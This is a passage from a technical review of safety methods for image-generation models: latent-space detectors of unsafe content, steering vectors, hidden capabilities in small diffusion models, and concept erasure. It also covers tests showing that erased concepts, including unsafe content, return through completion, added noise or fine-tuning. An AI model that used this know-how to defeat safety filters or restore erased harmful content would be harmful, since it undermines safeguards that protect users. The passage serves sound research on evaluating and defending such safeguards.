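*FLOWGUARD* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) checks the latent itself for unsafe content. It replaces the generator's decoder with a simple linear formula that turns a noisy latent into a rough picture of 128 by 128 pixels, blurs away some of the noise, and passes the result to an image classifier. The researchers trained the classifier on pictures from five generators, starting with nearly finished ones and moving on to noisier ones. The labels came from the finished pictures. For a generator not used in training, they fitted only a new linear formula,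 which needs no safety labels.

| Detector | Input | Step | Basis of the labels | Accuracy on familiar sources (%) | Accuracy on new sources (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-Generation Detection | Predicted noise | 5 | Where the prompt came from | 91 | 90 (4chan), 93 (Lexica) |
| Wukong | U-Net activations | 10 | Finished picture | 95 | 86 (I2P), 92 (CoPro) |
| FlowGuard | Decoded latent | 20 | Finished picture | 86 to 91 (five generators) | 74 to 89 (four generators) |

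The detectors had different tasks, so their accuracies are not directly comparable. Of the new generators, FlowGuard did best on Z-Image, a recent transformer model, and worst on SDXL, where it missed a third of the unsafe pictures. Versions of Wukong for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 did about as well as the one for SDXL.

### What each detector reads

FlowGuard is the easiest to interpret because it receives neither the prompt nor the denoiser's activations, so it can respond only to the unfinished picture. As the noise cleared, its score on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms rose from 0.75 at the noisiest steps tested to 0.95 near the end. FlowGuard works across generators because a half-finished nude looks much the same whichever model produces it. For the same reason, its success is little evidence of how any of those models represents nudity internally.

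Yang, Shi and colleagues describe In-Generation Detection as predicting whether a picture will be unsafe, but they trained it by labelling every I2P prompt "unsafe" and every COCO caption "safe" without checking the pictures. The detector flagged about 90 percent of the I2P prompts. Schramowski and colleagues had found that only 39 percent of the pictures Stable Diffusion 1.4 makes from I2P are unsafe. If version 1.5 behaves similarly, more than half of the I2P pictures the detector flagged would have been harmless.

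I2P and COCO also differ in ways unrelated to safety. Many I2P prompts ask for digital art and list artists or styles, while COCO captions describe everyday photographs, so a detector could separate the two by recognising art. The 4chan prompts partly reduce this problem, because their collectors chose toxic sentences that were structured like COCO captions. But the only harmless prompts that Yang, Shi and colleagues describe come from COCO, so a detector could have done well on all three collections by learning how the denoiser responds to COCO captions and flagging everything else.

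The predicted noise itself could reflect either the prompt or the picture. A noisy latent is a weighted sum of the clean latent and the noise, so subtracting the predicted noise gives the model's current guess at the clean latent:

$$\hat z_0=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\,z_t-\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}\;\hat\epsilon$$

Here $\hat\epsilon$ is the noise that the denoiser predicts from z_t, t and c, and ᾱ_t is a number between zero and one that falls as the noise level rises. The guess depends heavily on the text embedding c at step 5, when z_t shows little of the picture, and much less at later steps.

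The detector's results at different steps fit this account. Its ranking score (the chance that it scores a random unsafe example higher than a random safe one) was 0.95 at step 5, 0.88 at step 15 and 0.96 at step 50. A detector that relied only on the emerging picture should improve throughout, as FlowGuard does. The dip could mark a change from using the prompt's influence to using the picture, or it could be an accident of training.

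Wukong's labels come from pictures, so its training rewarded it for predicting the picture. But the activations it reads have already passed through many cross-attention layers, which add information from the prompt. At the first step, when the latent is pure noise, its ranking score was already above 0.7 on all three collections. Whatever the unsafe cases had in common at that step almost certainly came from the prompt. The score then rose to a peak within the first ten steps, which could be because the picture was emerging or because the prompt's influence had become easier to detect.

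### A detector that reads the prompt's contribution

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, built a detector that shows how far the prompt's influence alone can go. They take the activations H from one layer in the two runs that classifier-free guidance compares, one with the prompt p and one with an empty prompt, and subtract:

$$D_t=H_t^{p}-H_t^{\varnothing}$$

D_t mainly measures the prompt's effect. Anything the latent contributes equally to both runs cancels out, and D_t would be zero if the prompt had no effect. The latent still has some influence, because the same words may change a half-finished church and a half-finished garage differently. The researchers summarise D_t at steps 5, 10 and 15 by its average and its typical size in each channel, then train a linear probe on 144 examples of the unsafe concept and 256 harmless ones.

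They set each detector's threshold to flag 5 percent of ordinary harmless prompts. Their own detector caught between 92 and 96 percent of the unsafe prompts, depending on the generator, while In-Generation Detection caught 76 to 91 percent and Wukong 76 to 87 percent. A detector can match or beat these scores using little besides the prompt's influence, so good results on such prompt collections are not evidence that it recognises what the picture shows.

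The comparison is somewhat unfair to Wukong. Li, Wu and colleagues want to stop unsafe requests whether or not they produce an unsafe picture, so Wukong is marked down for correctly letting through a prompt that happens to produce a harmless one.

Filters that read only the text did far worse, and the best caught about 43 percent. This suggests that the denoiser turns the prompt into a form that is easier to classify, much as Moon and colleagues found with Pikachu. However, the text filters were existing tools, while the new probe had been trained on examples of the concept it was meant to detect. A probe trained on the text embeddings of the same 400 examples would show how much the denoiser adds, but Li, Wu and colleagues do not report one.

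### The control that would separate them

Most unsafe pictures come from prompts that suggest them, so a detector can usually succeed by using either the prompt or the picture. To find out which it uses, an experimenter has to test it on cases where only one of the two is unsafe.

One method is to vary the wording of the prompts while keeping the visual outcome the same. The experimenter would write two groups of prompts with as little wording in common as possible, generate pictures, and keep equal numbers with and without the unsafe content from each group. They would then train a detector on the first group and test it on the second. Its accuracy should hardly change if it relies on the picture, but should drop a lot if it has learned the effect of particular words.

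None of the three detector studies ran this test on prompts known to produce the same pictures. Yang, Shi and colleagues came close when they compared sexual I2P prompts with versions disguised to evade filters. The two sets formed separate groups in a plot of the text embeddings but overlapped in a plot of the predicted noise. The overlap hints at a shared pattern, but they didn't check that the two sets produced the same pictures. Yang, Pan and colleagues changed the generator rather than the wording.

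Wukong's results on I2P come closest to the full test, because the detector had trained on quite different prompts and the labels came from the pictures. Its ranking score on I2P was 0.88, compared with 0.82 for the best text filter. On its own held-out prompts, the scores were 0.95 and 0.78. Wukong's advantage shrank from 0.17 to 0.06 on unfamiliar prompts, so part of what it had learned was probably specific to how its training prompts were written.

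Another method is to keep the prompt fixed and change only the starting latent. Liu and colleagues made ten pictures from every prompt, so their data allow this comparison. In one of their examples, a prompt about two lovers produced a harmless close-up of hands from one starting latent and a picture labelled "sexual" from another. But Liu and colleagues don't report how well Wukong distinguishes pictures from the same prompt.

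Wukong's overall accuracy doesn't prove that it reads anything from the picture. About 54 percent of the pictures in the collection were unsafe, and 90 percent of the prompts gave at least one unsafe picture in ten, so many prompts gave both kinds. Even so, a detector that used only how often each prompt leads to unsafe pictures could be right at most 96 percent of the time, slightly more often than Wukong. That would happen if 40 percent of the prompts gave exactly one unsafe picture in ten and each of the rest gave only safe or only unsafe pictures. The real prompts are unlikely to be divided so conveniently, and Wukong probably does read something from the picture.

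Liu and colleagues also describe an example that suggests a third method. They began a picture with a prompt about a girl covered in blood and switched after one step to a prompt about a dog on the grass. The finished picture still contained blood. If a detector flagged such a picture at step 10, the dog prompt could not be the reason. They used the example to show that early steps matter and did not report Wukong's output for it.

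Researchers have given more attention to the reverse case, where suspicious words have a harmless meaning. Li, Wu and colleagues tested the detectors on 1,600 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, after training the trainable detectors on 200 similar prompts. In-Generation Detection wrongly flagged about 16 percent and Wukong about 20 percent on Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 5 percent for Li, Wu and colleagues' own detector and 38 percent for a text classifier. The two older detectors are evidently less sensitive to wording than the text classifier, but wording still affects them.

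Some newer systems avoid the ambiguity by using separate detectors for the prompt and the picture. In *InGuard* (Alibaba AAIG, 2026), one classifier checks the text embedding before generation starts, and another checks the estimated clean latent partway through. The latent classifier is trained first on ordinary photographs, without prompts, that a generator's encoder has compressed into latents, and then on labelled generations. Its accuracy is close to that of a classifier given the finished picture. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also checks estimates of the clean latent for unsafe content during generation.

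FlowGuard and InGuard's latent classifier can both recognise unsafe content well before the picture is finished. Neither system tests whether the denoiser represents that content or uses such a representation. Testing this requires changing the denoiser's activations.

### Directions in the U-Net's bottleneck

Li, Wu and colleagues got some of their best results from the middle block of the U-Net. On SDXL, a probe there detected 98 percent of the nudity prompts, compared with 74 percent at the earliest layer they examined. Researchers had already been using this block to change pictures for several years.

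A U-Net shrinks the latent and then expands it. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the latent is a grid of 64 by 64 positions, which the network reduces to 8 by 8 in the middle, with 1,280 numbers at each position. The activations at this narrowest point are known as h-space. Earlier work found that adding a suitable vector there changes a picture in a meaningful way, such as by putting a smile on a face. Skip connections carry other information around the middle block, so h-space does not contain everything about the picture.

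Finding a vector for a chosen concept used to require a separate classifier or a person to inspect candidate directions. Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, found a way to learn one from the model's own pictures. To learn "female", they generated 1,000 pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a woman". They added noise to these pictures and asked the same model to remove it, but gave it the prompt "a photo of a person". The model also received a vector v, added to its activations in h-space. With all the weights frozen, they adjusted only this vector:

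$$v^{*}=\arg\min_{v}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t^{+},t,c^{-},v)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here z_t⁺ is a noisy version of a picture that shows the concept, and c⁻ is the embedding of the prompt that omits it. This is the ordinary training loss with one new quantity to learn, the vector v. The prompt does not specify that the person is a woman, so the model can predict the noise better if v supplies that information. After training, the researchers replace h with h + v at every denoising step of a new picture.

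The vectors worked with prompts that were not used to train them. Li, Shen and colleagues measured the imbalance between men and women in pictures of 36 occupations, on a scale where zero means equal numbers and one means that everyone is the same sex. Adding the "male" or "female" vector at random reduced the average from 0.68 to 0.17, although both vectors had been learned from prompts about a "person". UCE, which edits the response to words, did nearly as well at 0.22. When the prompts also included the word "successful", the imbalance rose to 0.52 with UCE but only to 0.23 with the vectors, so the new word upset the edit to particular words much more than the change in h-space. The vectors worked less well for some occupations, such as construction workers, for whom the imbalance fell only from 1.00 to 0.80.

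### Adding a safety direction

To make generation safer, the researchers learned vectors that represent the absence of sexual or violent content. They first generated pictures from the prompt "a gorgeous person", using guidance to steer away from the word "sexual". They then had the model reconstruct these pictures from the same prompt without that guidance, so the vector had to reproduce the guidance's effect. They made an "anti-violence" vector in the same way, starting from the prompt "a scene", and added the two vectors.

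With this combined vector, the share of I2P pictures that NudeNet or Q16 flagged fell from 41 to 27 percent on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The rate fell from 38 to 22 percent for sexual content and from 44 to 30 percent for violence. Rates in the other five categories fell by similar amounts, although neither vector was meant for harassment or self-harm. Nudity and violence may account for much of what the detectors flag in those categories, or the vector may make pictures milder in general.

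This was a respectable result in 2023 but not the best available, since Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers with text, reached 20 percent without any vector. Adding the vector lowered this to 16 percent, so the two methods removed partly different pictures. The researchers also learned new vectors inside a model from which ESD had erased nudity, and these reduced its sexual pictures from 18 to 13 percent of the total. ESD had evidently left something that a vector in h-space could act on.

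The combined vector reduces unsafe content across thousands of differently worded prompts, which is evidence for a causal effect that doesn't depend on a particular word. But Li, Shen and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors of the same size. Measures of picture quality changed only slightly, so the vector wasn't simply ruining the pictures. Adding vectors for more of the seven categories reduced unsafe content further, but the pictures got worse and matched their prompts less closely.

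It's also unclear whether the vector acts on a representation of nudity, because a vector that puts clothes on people would give the same numbers. The researchers also tried the more direct approach of learning a "sexual" vector and subtracting it. This reduced the rate for sexual prompts only from 37 to 30 percent, while the "anti-sexual" vector reduced it to 22 percent. They suggest that subtraction pushes the activations into a range the vector was not trained for. Another possible explanation is that adding clothes is easier than removing nudity.

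### Vectors learned from prompted pictures

Every picture used to find these safety vectors was generated from a prompt, and the word "sexual" or "violence" determined how the pictures differed from ordinary ones. The vector may therefore just reproduce what the word would have added through cross-attention. If so, it shows that the text affects h-space, but not that the denoiser represents the content independently.

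The training procedure partly answers the question, because the model never receives the concept's name while the vector is being learned. The loss depends only on how well the model reconstructs the pictures, so the vector has to capture something visible in them. After training, the vector can change pictures whose prompts contain no related word, so the denoiser can respond to the content without receiving it as text.

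The choice of pictures is harder to defend, because pictures steered away from "violence" lack only what the model associates with that word, which may be only part of what people would call violent. If other phrases lead to different kinds of violent scenes, the vector may miss them, much as a word-targeted edit would. This may partly explain why two-thirds of the unsafe I2P pictures remained. The pictures may also share a style or layout unrelated to violence, which the vector's 81,920 adjustable numbers could encode too.

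A vector can also be effective without being what the model normally uses, because the optimisation can settle on any input to h-space that improves the reconstruction. An experimenter could test whether the model relies on the same direction by checking whether it is stronger in ordinary runs that produce violent pictures, and then removing that component instead of adding a constant vector. Li, Shen and colleagues report neither test.

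The researchers also learned vectors from pictures that no prompt had produced. They used CelebA, a collection of 202,000 photographs of faces that people had labelled, to learn vectors for "male", "young", "smile" and "eyeglasses", with only "a face" as the prompt. In their examples, the vectors added the intended features to generated pictures but also moved faces toward the centre, where most faces in the collection are, so real photographs introduce unwanted associations too. This is better evidence for visual content that doesn't depend on a word, because no text encoder was used to make the training pictures. But it consists of a few examples without measured rates, and the researchers did not repeat the experiment for nudity or violence.

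## Models that can draw what their prompts do not call up

Li, Shen and colleagues added vectors to h-space that changed features the prompt did not mention. A model may therefore be able to draw things that ordinary prompts never produce. If so, a model that fails to draw a church on request may still be able to draw one, even if someone has edited it to forget churches. This is easiest to study in small models that researchers train themselves, because they know exactly what each model was trained on.

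### Small blue circles

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion models on pictures of circles that were red or blue and large or small. The training set had 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles, and none of small blue ones. The researchers wanted to know when a model would learn to draw the missing combination. Each model received numbers giving the colour and size instead of a prompt. A separate classifier then checked the colour and size of the circle the model drew.

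Park and colleagues tracked learning in what they call a concept space, which has one axis for each independent property of the pictures. If red and large count as 0 and blue and small as 1, a large red circle lies at (0, 0) and a small blue one at (1, 1). At many points during training, they asked the model for small blue circles and recorded how often it got the colour right and how often it got the size right. These two numbers give a position in the space, so a training run traces a path that should end at (1, 1).

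The path did not go there directly. At first the models drew one of the combinations they had seen, and which one depended on what the researchers call the concept signal:

$$\sigma_i=\left|\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|$$

Here z is the list of properties, and G is the process that turns it into a picture. The signal measures how much the picture changes when property i changes. When red and blue differed sharply, the models learned colour first and drew large blue circles. When the sizes differed more, they learned size first and drew small red circles.

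Later, the path turned abruptly towards (1, 1). Park and colleagues suspected that by this point the model could already vary colour and size separately, even though it was still drawing the wrong circles. They tested this in two ways on copies of the model saved at different stages of training. In one, they added or subtracted the component for a property, such as "blue", in the vectors that carry the input through the model. In the other, they exaggerated the input, for example by asking for a stronger blue than they wanted.

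With ordinary inputs, some of the five training runs produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 steps, while others never did. Neither intervention worked before about 6,000 steps, but from then on all five runs succeeded with either one.

Park and colleagues conclude that learning has two phases. The model first acquires a hidden capability to vary the properties independently, then learns to connect the ordinary input to that capability. To check this, they took the component that processes the input from a fully trained model and put it into copies saved earlier in training. These copies drew small blue circles from ordinary inputs, starting at about the stage when the interventions began to work. The rest of the network could apparently draw such circles for some time before the model learned to connect the ordinary input.

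The interventions failed before 6,000 steps. Simply forcing blue into the picture would have worked at any stage, so they must have relied on something the model had learned. But both act through the input or the vectors derived from it, so they show only that the model could respond to a signal it did not normally receive, not that it could draw small blue circles without any signal.

The researchers found a larger gap with CelebA, the collection of labelled face photographs, when they withheld pictures of women wearing hats. Changing the internal vectors produced such pictures, and the success rate rose clearly after about 500,000 training steps. Ordinary inputs still did not reliably produce them after two million steps, so the second phase never arrived during the experiment.

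Incomplete labels also kept ordinary inputs from producing images that a model could draw. In an experiment with circles and triangles, Park and colleagues removed the colour from some of the labels for red triangles. As they removed more, requests for blue triangles gave purple triangles and then red ones. With half the labels incomplete, three of five runs still failed on ordinary inputs after 2,000 steps, but exaggerating the blue in the input gave perfect results after about 1,000. Web captions often omit things that a picture shows, so large models may have similar gaps. Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh also study concepts that are rare in the training data or missing from captions in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, and try to produce them by steering activations.

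The small models had not yet learned to connect an input to something they could draw. Concept erasure might leave a large model in a similar state by breaking a connection it had already learned.

### Avoidance and removal

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an erasure method can work. Guidance-based avoidance changes the model's response to the prompt, so the model steers away from a concept it could still draw. Destruction-based removal makes the model less likely to draw the concept under any circumstances. Roughly, avoidance changes the part of the guidance formula that represents what the prompt adds, and removal changes the part that represents what the model tends to draw without a prompt.

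UCE is a natural example of avoidance, since it edits only the matrices through which text enters the denoiser. Gradient ascent is a candidate for removal. It reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights so that the model gets worse at predicting the noise in pictures of the concept. Another candidate is Task Vector, which first fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept better and then moves the original weights θ* in the opposite direction:

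$$\theta_{\text{edited}}=\theta^{*}-\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta^{*})$$

The number α sets the strength of the edit.

Removal in this sense does not guarantee that the information is gone. A model could make churches unlikely by recognising the first signs of a steeple and steering the picture toward something else, which would require it to represent churches quite well. The preprint describes removal as suppressing or eliminating the knowledge itself, while the abstract of the version published at the NeurIPS conference defines it as reducing the "unconditional likelihood" of the concept. Lu and colleagues add only that this may remove the concept entirely.

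### Finishing a picture that another model began

Lu and colleagues erased three artists' styles and ten objects, including "church", "parachute" and "French horn", from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then tried to bring each concept back without changing the prompt.

In the completion test, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model runs the rest. In the inpainting test, the edited model fills a hole in the middle of a picture of the erased concept. In the noise test, the sampling program adds extra noise after each step, so that the picture can differ more from what the model would usually produce. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column shows how often it recognised other concepts that the model should still be able to draw.

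| Method | Ordinary prompt | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Inpainting | Added noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.0 | 78.0 | 77.7 | – | – |
| UCE | 4.4 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 69.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 69.1 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 68.5 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 61.7 | 2.7 | 52.2 |
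| Task Vector | 2.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 66.8 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 63.8 | 1.1 | 52.8 |

All six methods look successful with ordinary prompts. But when the original model supplied the first five steps, the concept returned in 42.7 percent of the pictures made with UCE and 1.1 percent of those made with gradient ascent.

The UCE result also suggests that the original denoiser can often complete a church from a faint beginning without the word "church", though less often than with the word throughout, when it succeeds 78 percent of the time. Lu and colleagues used the empty prompt as UCE's substitute for the erased name, and UCE leaves the self-attention layers and ResNet blocks unchanged. The UCE model should therefore finish a picture of a church much as the original would if someone deleted the word after five steps.

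It is harder to say how much of the church was already there after five steps. In Liu, Zhang and Long's example, blood survived a change of prompt after a single step, which suggests that the earliest steps can determine much of the picture. The more steps the original model carries out, the less the edited model has to contribute. If the original did all 50, the score would be 78 percent even if the edited model contained no knowledge of churches. STEREO's rise from 3.2 to 21.2 percent between 5 and 10 steps may therefore show remaining knowledge, or simply that the original had already drawn more of the picture.

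The differences between methods are more informative, because every edited model started from the same kind of half-finished picture. The model edited with gradient ascent drew the concept only 1.1 percent of the time, so five steps by the original model do not force the concept to appear. Gradient ascent also damaged the model, which drew other concepts recognisably only 52 percent of the time, but not enough to explain a rate so close to zero. The model may have lost the concept, or it may actively steer away from it. The low rate is consistent with both.

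### Holes and noise

The inpainting scores are much closer together, from 61.7 to 69.1 percent for the edited models, mainly because of how Lu and colleagues measured them. The hole was 225 by 225 pixels in a 512 by 512 picture, or about 19 percent of the area. The classifier judged the whole picture, including the 81 percent that the original model had drawn, so it could still recognize a church even if the edited model filled the hole with blank wall.

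Interpreting these scores requires knowing how often the classifier recognises the concept when the hole is left grey, which Lu and colleagues don't report. If it were 60 percent of the time, gradient ascent's filling would have added almost nothing, and UCE's only nine points.

The reported CLIP scores for the filled area alone avoid the problem but raise another. The original model scored 29.5 and the edited ones between 22.7 and 26.9. The model edited with gradient ascent scored 24.8, but its pictures from ordinary prompts scored 24.3 even though the classifier almost never recognised the concept in them. A CLIP score of about 25 is therefore weak evidence that the concept is present. The two measures also rank the methods differently. Gradient ascent did best on whole-picture accuracy, while STEREO and ESD-u did better on CLIP scores for the filled area.

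In one more striking example, a model still filled a hole in *The Starry Night* with a recognisable continuation of the painting after Task Vector had erased Van Gogh's style. But the surrounding picture has plenty of swirls and brushstrokes to extend, so a model might do this without any general knowledge of Van Gogh.

The noise test has an advantage over completion and inpainting because it gives the model no visual clue. But Lu and colleagues made 24 pictures for each prompt with different amounts of noise and kept the one that CLIP scored as closest to the concept, which makes success more likely. ESD-u drew the erased concept in 1 percent of pictures from ordinary prompts. In 24 independent attempts at that rate, at least one would succeed about 21 percent of the time (1 − 0.99²⁴). ESD-u scored 28 percent in the noise test.

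Much of the effect also appears without any unusual noise. The standard sampling program for these models adds no randomness after the starting latent, while other common programs add some at every step. With one of these other programs, the erased concept returned in 14 percent of ESD-u's pictures, 21 percent of ESD-x's and 18 percent of UCE's. The noise test raised UCE's figure by less than four percentage points. A developer who tests an erasure with only one sampling program could easily overestimate how well it works.

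Gradient ascent and STEREO scored below 3 percent in the noise test, even with the same 24 attempts. So the procedure doesn't find the concept in every model, and the higher scores for UCE and ESD probably come from something those models retained.

Lu and colleagues also examined what the models drew in place of the erased concept as they strengthened the edit. Gradient ascent and Task Vector moved the pictures steadily towards one consistent alternative, whereas ESD produced a variety of unrelated pictures. The researchers take this as a sign that ESD disrupts guidance and leaves the concept intact. This only modestly supports their distinction, because ESD's training target already pushes the model's response to the name towards its response to an empty prompt or beyond. The researchers also note that such avoidance can produce consistent alternatives.

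In the preprint, Lu and colleagues also report that searches for text inputs that restore the concept succeeded much more often with UCE and ESD than with gradient ascent, Task Vector or STEREO. In its abstract, they stress the tension between resisting such inputs and limiting side effects. In the published version, they put more weight on tests that leave the text unchanged, and conclude that most existing methods make models avoid concepts without removing them.

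The published version adds a test in which a classifier detects traces of the concept in the noisy latent and steers each denoising step towards them. This revealed the concept even in some models where other tests had not. But the classifier itself learned the concept from labelled latents, so if it steers strongly enough, some of what appears in the picture may come from the classifier rather than the image generator.

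### Concepts that return after fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune released models on new pictures, and this can also undo an erasure. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested this effect in *Unstable Unlearning*. They erased 100 celebrities, three objects (automobiles, ships and birds), or four categories of unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Then they fine-tuned each model on other material of the same general kind, such as pictures of other celebrities.

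The table shows the percentage of pictures that contained the erased concept before and after fine-tuning, for four of the seven methods. EraseDiff retrains the denoiser, as ESD does. For unsafe content, the researchers used I2P prompts that were especially likely to produce it and judged the pictures with Q16.

| Method | Celebrities: before | Celebrities: after | Objects: before | Objects: after | Unsafe content: before | Unsafe content: after |
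|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 | 54.7 | 84.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 87.6 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 27.5 | 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 64.9 | 67.0 |

The celebrity results are strong evidence that erasure left information behind. Pictures of other people cannot teach a model what a particular actor looks like, so the edited ESD and EraseDiff models must still have contained most of what they needed to draw the erased faces. But the prompts named the celebrities, so the experiment does not show that the models represent the faces independently of the names.

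For objects, the fine-tuning data are a more plausible source. Suriyakumar and colleagues call the data unrelated because they exclude the erased objects, but pictures of trucks show wheels and windows, which automobiles also have. Even so, such pictures seem unlikely to teach a model that had completely lost automobiles, ships and birds to draw them almost every time.

Erased concepts sometimes returned in response to prompts that did not mention them. After MACE had erased five objects and the researchers had fine-tuned the model, a prompt for an aeroplane produced an automobile. Erased concepts returned in this way with four of the seven methods on at least one set of objects.

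In the completion test, where the original model began the picture, the erased concept returned more often with UCE than with any other method, but it hardly ever returned after fine-tuning. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that UCE withstands fine-tuning because it edits only the cross-attention layers, redirecting the concept's name. The model may still be able to draw the concept, but fine-tuning on other names would do little to restore the link between the concept and its name. How easily fine-tuning reverses an erasure is therefore a poor measure of how much the model retains. UCE's stability on unsafe content is even less informative, because 65 percent of the pictures were already unsafe before fine-tuning.

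Suriyakumar and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, using a simplified denoiser that predicts the noise by multiplying the noisy latent x_t by a matrix W. In this model, forgetting a concept means that W has no output in some subspace, or PW = 0, where P is the projection onto that subspace. They derive a lower bound on how strongly fine-tuning pushes W back into the subspace and attribute the push to overlap between the concept and the fine-tuning data.

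However, the overlap turns out to play no part. At the start of fine-tuning, the gradient of the loss within the forgotten subspace is

$$P\,\nabla_W L=2PW\,\mathbb{E}[x_t x_t^{\top}]-2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,P=-2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,P$$

The fine-tuning pictures enter only through the average 𝔼[x_t x_tᵀ], and that term vanishes because PW = 0. The remaining term comes from the random noise, which extends in every direction whatever the pictures show. If the pictures contain nothing in the forgotten subspace, the generator learns to remove everything there as noise, which would not bring the concept back. Concepts do return in the experiments, but this mathematical model does not explain why.

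A study of much simpler networks gives a better idea of what might happen. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to recognise logical clauses, such as "these four inputs are all true". In networks this small, researchers can find each clause in the weights. The team erased one clause, fine-tuned the network on the others, and counted the erased clause as recovered if the network detected at least 80 percent of its cases.

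The clause came back in 83 percent of runs after Task Vector and 46 percent after gradient ascent. It never came back after distillation, which trains a different network to imitate the original only on data without the target clause. Task Vector and gradient ascent left the pattern of weights for the clause almost unchanged, while the distilled network had a completely different pattern.

The researchers also found that, on average, more than 95 percent of the weight movement during fine-tuning ran parallel to the change that Task Vector had made. For a clause with four inputs, random movement would average about 42 percent. Fine-tuning on the other clauses thus tended to reverse the erasure, probably because the clauses shared neurons.

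Of the methods Lu and colleagues tested on image generators, gradient ascent looked the most like removal. In these small networks, though, it suppressed the concept thoroughly while hardly changing the weights that encode it. This shows that such suppression can happen, but the networks are far too simple to establish whether it happens in Stable Diffusion.

### A test may supply the concept it claims to find

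The main objection to these experiments is that the test itself may supply the concept. The completion test provides an outline, the added classifier provides a direction to follow, and fine-tuning provides new pictures. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that erased models can reconstruct pictures of the erased concept without any text, but that a naive version of this test also works on an untrained network with random weights.

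An untrained network is a useful control because it has no visual knowledge, but it is easy to beat on tests that depend on general skills. Any working image generator can draw walls, windows and sky, so it might complete a church from an outline even if its training data contained no churches. A model trained from scratch on the same data with the concept removed is a fairer comparison.

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) made this comparison with image classifiers, which take much less computation to retrain than generators. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and removed the class "airplane" from trained networks with several unlearning methods. They also trained ten networks without any airplane pictures. To test what remained, they froze each network's internal layers and trained a linear probe on their output, using labelled pictures from all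 ten classes. Separately, they fine-tuned the networks on five airplane pictures and counted the epochs (passes through the training data) until accuracy on new airplane pictures reached 90 percent.

| Network | Airplanes recognised by the probe (%) | Runs that relearned airplanes | Epochs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2 | – | – |
| Retrained without airplanes | 45.1 | 7 of 10 | 44–48 |
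| SCRUB | 46.0 | 3 of 3 | 4–5 |
| SSD | 70.2 | 3 of 3 | 25–35 |
| POUR-D | 70.2 | 2 of 3 | 15–16 |
| Amnesiac | 74.7 | 0 of 3 | – |

After unlearning, all four edited networks classified almost no pictures as airplanes, so the erasure looked complete from their outputs. But the probe still recognised airplanes at least 70 percent of the time in three of the networks.

The probe recognised 45 percent of airplanes even in the retrained network, which had never trained on that class. That network had learned other features, such as those of ships and birds, and the probe could combine them to recognise many airplanes. Part of this general knowledge may have come from earlier training on CIFAR-100, a related image collection that all the CIFAR-10 networks trained on first. The 70 percent or more found after unlearning should therefore be compared with 45 percent rather than the 10 percent expected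 from guessing, and only the difference is evidence that unlearning left something specific to airplanes.

Relearning tests need the same baseline. Seven of the ten retrained networks learned to recognise airplanes from five examples, so relearning a class does not show that a network had retained it. SSD and POUR-D relearned airplanes faster than the retrained networks and kept more of their accuracy on the other classes, which suggests that they had retained something.

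The two tests sometimes gave opposite results. Amnesiac had a high probe score, but its networks never relearned airplanes within the time allowed. SCRUB's probe score was nearly the same as the retrained network's, yet it relearned fastest. By then it misclassified every picture from the other classes, so its speed is weak evidence of what it had retained. Yong and colleagues also found that SCRUB's internal representations differed from those of retrained networks in other ways, so a network can resemble a retrained one on a probe without having the same representations.

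These findings come from classifiers, and there is no reason to expect the same percentages in generators. But they show that the completion test needs a comparison with a generator that never learned the concept. Lu and colleagues compare edited models only with the original and with one another. Suppose a generator had never learned churches but had seen many castles and town halls. If it completed a church from the same five steps in 30 percent of cases, most of UCE's 42.7 percent would reflect general skill. If it did so in only 2 percent, UCE's score would be good evidence that knowledge of churches remained.

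Park and colleagues had a control of this kind, because they applied the same intervention to earlier copies of their models and it failed. The objection is also somewhat weaker against the fine-tuning experiment with celebrities, since a face is too specific for a model to assemble from pictures of other people. This reason does not apply to objects such as churches and automobiles.

Retraining a generator as large as Stable Diffusion without one concept would be expensive, but researchers could do it with smaller models. For nudity, Stable Diffusion 2.0 is an approximate baseline because its training data was filtered. Researchers could compare how often this model and an erased version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 complete the same kinds of unfinished pictures. The filter probably missed some pictures, and the two models have different text encoders, though using an empty prompt would largely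 remove the effect of that difference. Lu and colleagues did not test harmful content, and they name violence as an example of a concept outside their study.

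## Sparse features for a concept before and after erasure

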